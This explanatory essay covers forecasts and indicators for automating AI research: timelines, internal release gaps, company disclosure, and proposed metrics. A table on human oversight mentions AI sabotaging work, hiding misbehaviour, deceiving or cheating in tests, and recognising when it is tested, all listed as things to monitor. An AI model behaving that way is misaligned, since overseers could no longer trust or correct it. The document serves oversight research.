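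Since the interviews, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement warning that their companies "could be close to automating AI research". According to Field, the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The concern is no longer confined to a few specialists, but the statement gives no date for when this automation might happen.

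### Reasons for later dates

The interviewees who doubted that self-improvement was near most often thought it needed a breakthrough, for example in memory, creativity or research taste. Some thought AI would first have to learn to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Developers can't easily train a model to have field-changing ideas, because such ideas are rare and even experienced researchers can't reliably recognise them in advance. Models have done poorly on tests of choosing research problems, which supports this concern, although they have improved quickly at designing experiments.

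Progress could also slow because its inputs grow more slowly. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Automated research would have to make up for that before it could speed up overall progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that AI was advancing at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent.

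That is hard to reconcile with the group's November finding that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the same scenario. AI may help research more at a given level of ability than the scenario assumed, or METR's estimate may be too high.

Companies or governments might also choose to go slower. The AI Futures Project's dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, although the forecasters want one. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 while it made its research environments more secure and extended its monitoring.

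The recent record of forecasting is a reason not to push the dates back too far. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Experts underestimated progress, and so did superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted within six months typically took 6 to 18 months. If longer predictions also took one to three times as long as forecast, the automated researcher that OpenAI promised in September 2026 to deliver in 18 months would arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.

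### Why outsiders may miss it

Companies use their strongest models internally first, and they may delay releasing them for longer as the models become more useful for research. Of the 20 interviewees with a clear view, ten expected companies to keep for themselves any models that could do AI research. Four expected a public release, and six thought it would vary or expected something in between, such as selling a weaker version.

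Interviewees who expected secrecy mostly mentioned competition and scarce compute. One suggested that $100,000 of compute might produce research worth $1 million in salaries, in which case selling it to customers would be a poor use. Those who expected releases pointed to the companies' need for revenue and investment.

A fixed delay in releasing models hides a larger gap in capability as progress speeds up. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and a company holds its models back for six months, its best internal model has about three times the time horizon of the best public model. If progress became twice as fast, the same delay would hide a tenfold difference. Public benchmarks would show the acceleration only after the company released its models.

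Employment figures would show even less, because replacing 5,000 researchers and engineers at a leading AI company would lower American employment by about 0.003 per cent. The company also might not dismiss anyone at first. Toner and colleagues point out that AI could reduce researchers' role before hiring patterns changed, and that companies may even want more people while some essential tasks still require them.

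Inspectors can see more than the public can, but may not be able to publish it. METR negotiated the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything important, so the public at least knows that most of the best evidence is missing. Without that right, readers might have assumed the published evidence was complete.

Toner and colleagues warn that, at worst, AI research could accelerate enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems began to operate outside the company. They found in January 2026 that new transparency rules in California and the European Union did little to reveal how far companies had automated AI research. OpenAI now says the law should require companies to track and publish their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

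### What to measure

Toner and colleagues list indicators that experts proposed at their workshop. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, many of them similar to those indicators. The tables below combine the two lists, starting with tests and measures of AI progress.

| Indicator | What is counted | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
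| Long tasks | Length of task, in human time, that AI completes | Evaluators such as METR; companies | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| Messy tasks | Success on vague tasks that depend on context or other people | Few good tests exist | Success is hard to define and score |
| Learning on the fly | How well AI picks up and keeps new facts and skills | Few good tests exist | Results depend on what testers count as learning |
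| AI research benchmarks | Success at coding, experiments, ideas and research strategy | Evaluators; companies | Answers leak into training data; models reach the maximum score |
| People and AI compared | Results from people alone, AI alone and both together | Whoever runs the trial | Results depend on the experts and tasks chosen |
| Compute efficiency | Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | Mainly companies | Better data or larger runs can also cause the gain |

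Toner and colleagues arrange research benchmarks in four levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy. They suggest measuring how quickly AI moves from one level to the next. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. Tests such as TASTE and SnyderBench have since begun to cover ideas, but nobody has a good test of whether AI could direct a long research programme.

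The next group describes how a company does its research. Outsiders can estimate some of these figures from sources such as job profiles or reported spending, but only the company has the full records.

| Indicator | What is counted | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reports | How much faster researchers think AI makes them | Companies | People misjudge their own speed and stop counting tasks that AI has taken over |
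| Use of time | Hours spent coding, designing experiments or checking AI | Companies, with tracking software | Less time may still mean more mental effort |
| Delegated tasks | Size of tasks given to AI, and how often people intervene | Companies | Staff may give better AI harder tasks |
| New human tasks | Work that people take on as AI takes over their old tasks | Companies | A new task may soon be automated too |
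| Staffing | Numbers, seniority and performance of researchers | Companies; partly public | Hiring also follows funding and strategy |
| Use of compute | Shares for training, experiments, internal agents and customers | Companies; outside estimates | Customer demand changes the shares |
| Capital share | Compute as a share of research spending | Companies | Larger training runs raise it without automation |
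| Release gap | Time between internal use and public release | Companies | Safety testing or a chip shortage can cause delays |

The capital share of research spending can mislead as a measure of automation because it can rise even when AI does no more of the research. A company that spends $4 billion on research compute and $1 billion on research staff has a capital share of 80 per cent. If it doubles its compute spending to train a larger model, the share rises to 89 per cent. Separate figures for internal agents and training runs would show whether a rise came from more automation or from more training.

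Chan and colleagues also want to know whether people can still oversee the research.

| Indicator | What is counted | Who holds the data | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in choices such as launching a large training run | Companies, by survey | Staff may understate AI's influence |
| Permissions | Actions that AI may take without human approval | Companies | Approval may be a formality |
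| Defects | Errors in AI's work, by how carefully people reviewed it | Companies | Some errors surface much later or never |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to sabotage work or hide misbehaviour | Companies | AI may evade detection; some incidents are misunderstandings |
| Planted sabotage | Share of deliberate test attacks that oversight catches | Companies | AI told to misbehave may act differently from AI that does so unprompted |
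| Misalignment tests | How readily AI deceives, cheats or sabotages in tests | Companies; evaluators | AI may recognise the test |

These figures are most useful together. If a company lets AI make more decisions and finds fewer defects, its AI may be better, or its staff may be checking less carefully. Knowing how much time staff spend on review would help distinguish the two.

Companies might also exaggerate automation to attract investors or understate it to avoid regulation. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside organisations corroborate companies' figures and that governments collect the most sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. Toner and colleagues caution that strict legal requirements could lead company lawyers to stop staff from sharing information informally.

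Even accurate figures could give little warning, because most of these indicators record automation that has already happened, and progress may depend on one last human task. On a chart of automated tasks, a rise from 50 to 55 per cent would look the same as a rise from 95 to 100 per cent. But if AI does its share of the work 100 times as fast as people, then by Amdahl's law the first rise increases the overall speedup from 2.0 to 2.2 times, and the second increases it from 17 to 100 times.

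### One set of figures, several readings

Toner and colleagues found that workshop participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how research works. They describe four:

- In an explosion, AI takes over more and more of the work, and each improvement makes the next one come faster.
- In a fizzle, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but its abilities level off because further improvements become too hard to find.
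- Under Amdahl's law, AI never takes over some essential tasks, and these limit the pace.
- In an expanding pie, people keep finding new work that AI can't yet do, so they remain essential even if progress is very fast.

All four predict that in the early stages AI will do a growing share of research and progress may speed up somewhat. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI so far are therefore compatible with any of them.

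Each side can also explain away evidence against its view. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress saw a basic limit on AI's intelligence, while people who expected fast progress blamed the software connecting the models to the computer. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress think the gains will help automate the rest, while those who expect slow progress reply that AI has only done the easy tasks.

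Forecasters could state in advance what would change their minds. For example, someone who expects an explosion could name a share of research that AI must lead and the pace of progress they expect within a year of AI reaching it. If AI reached that share and the pace didn't rise, a fizzle or a remaining human bottleneck would become more likely. Records of what researchers still spent their time on would help distinguish the two.
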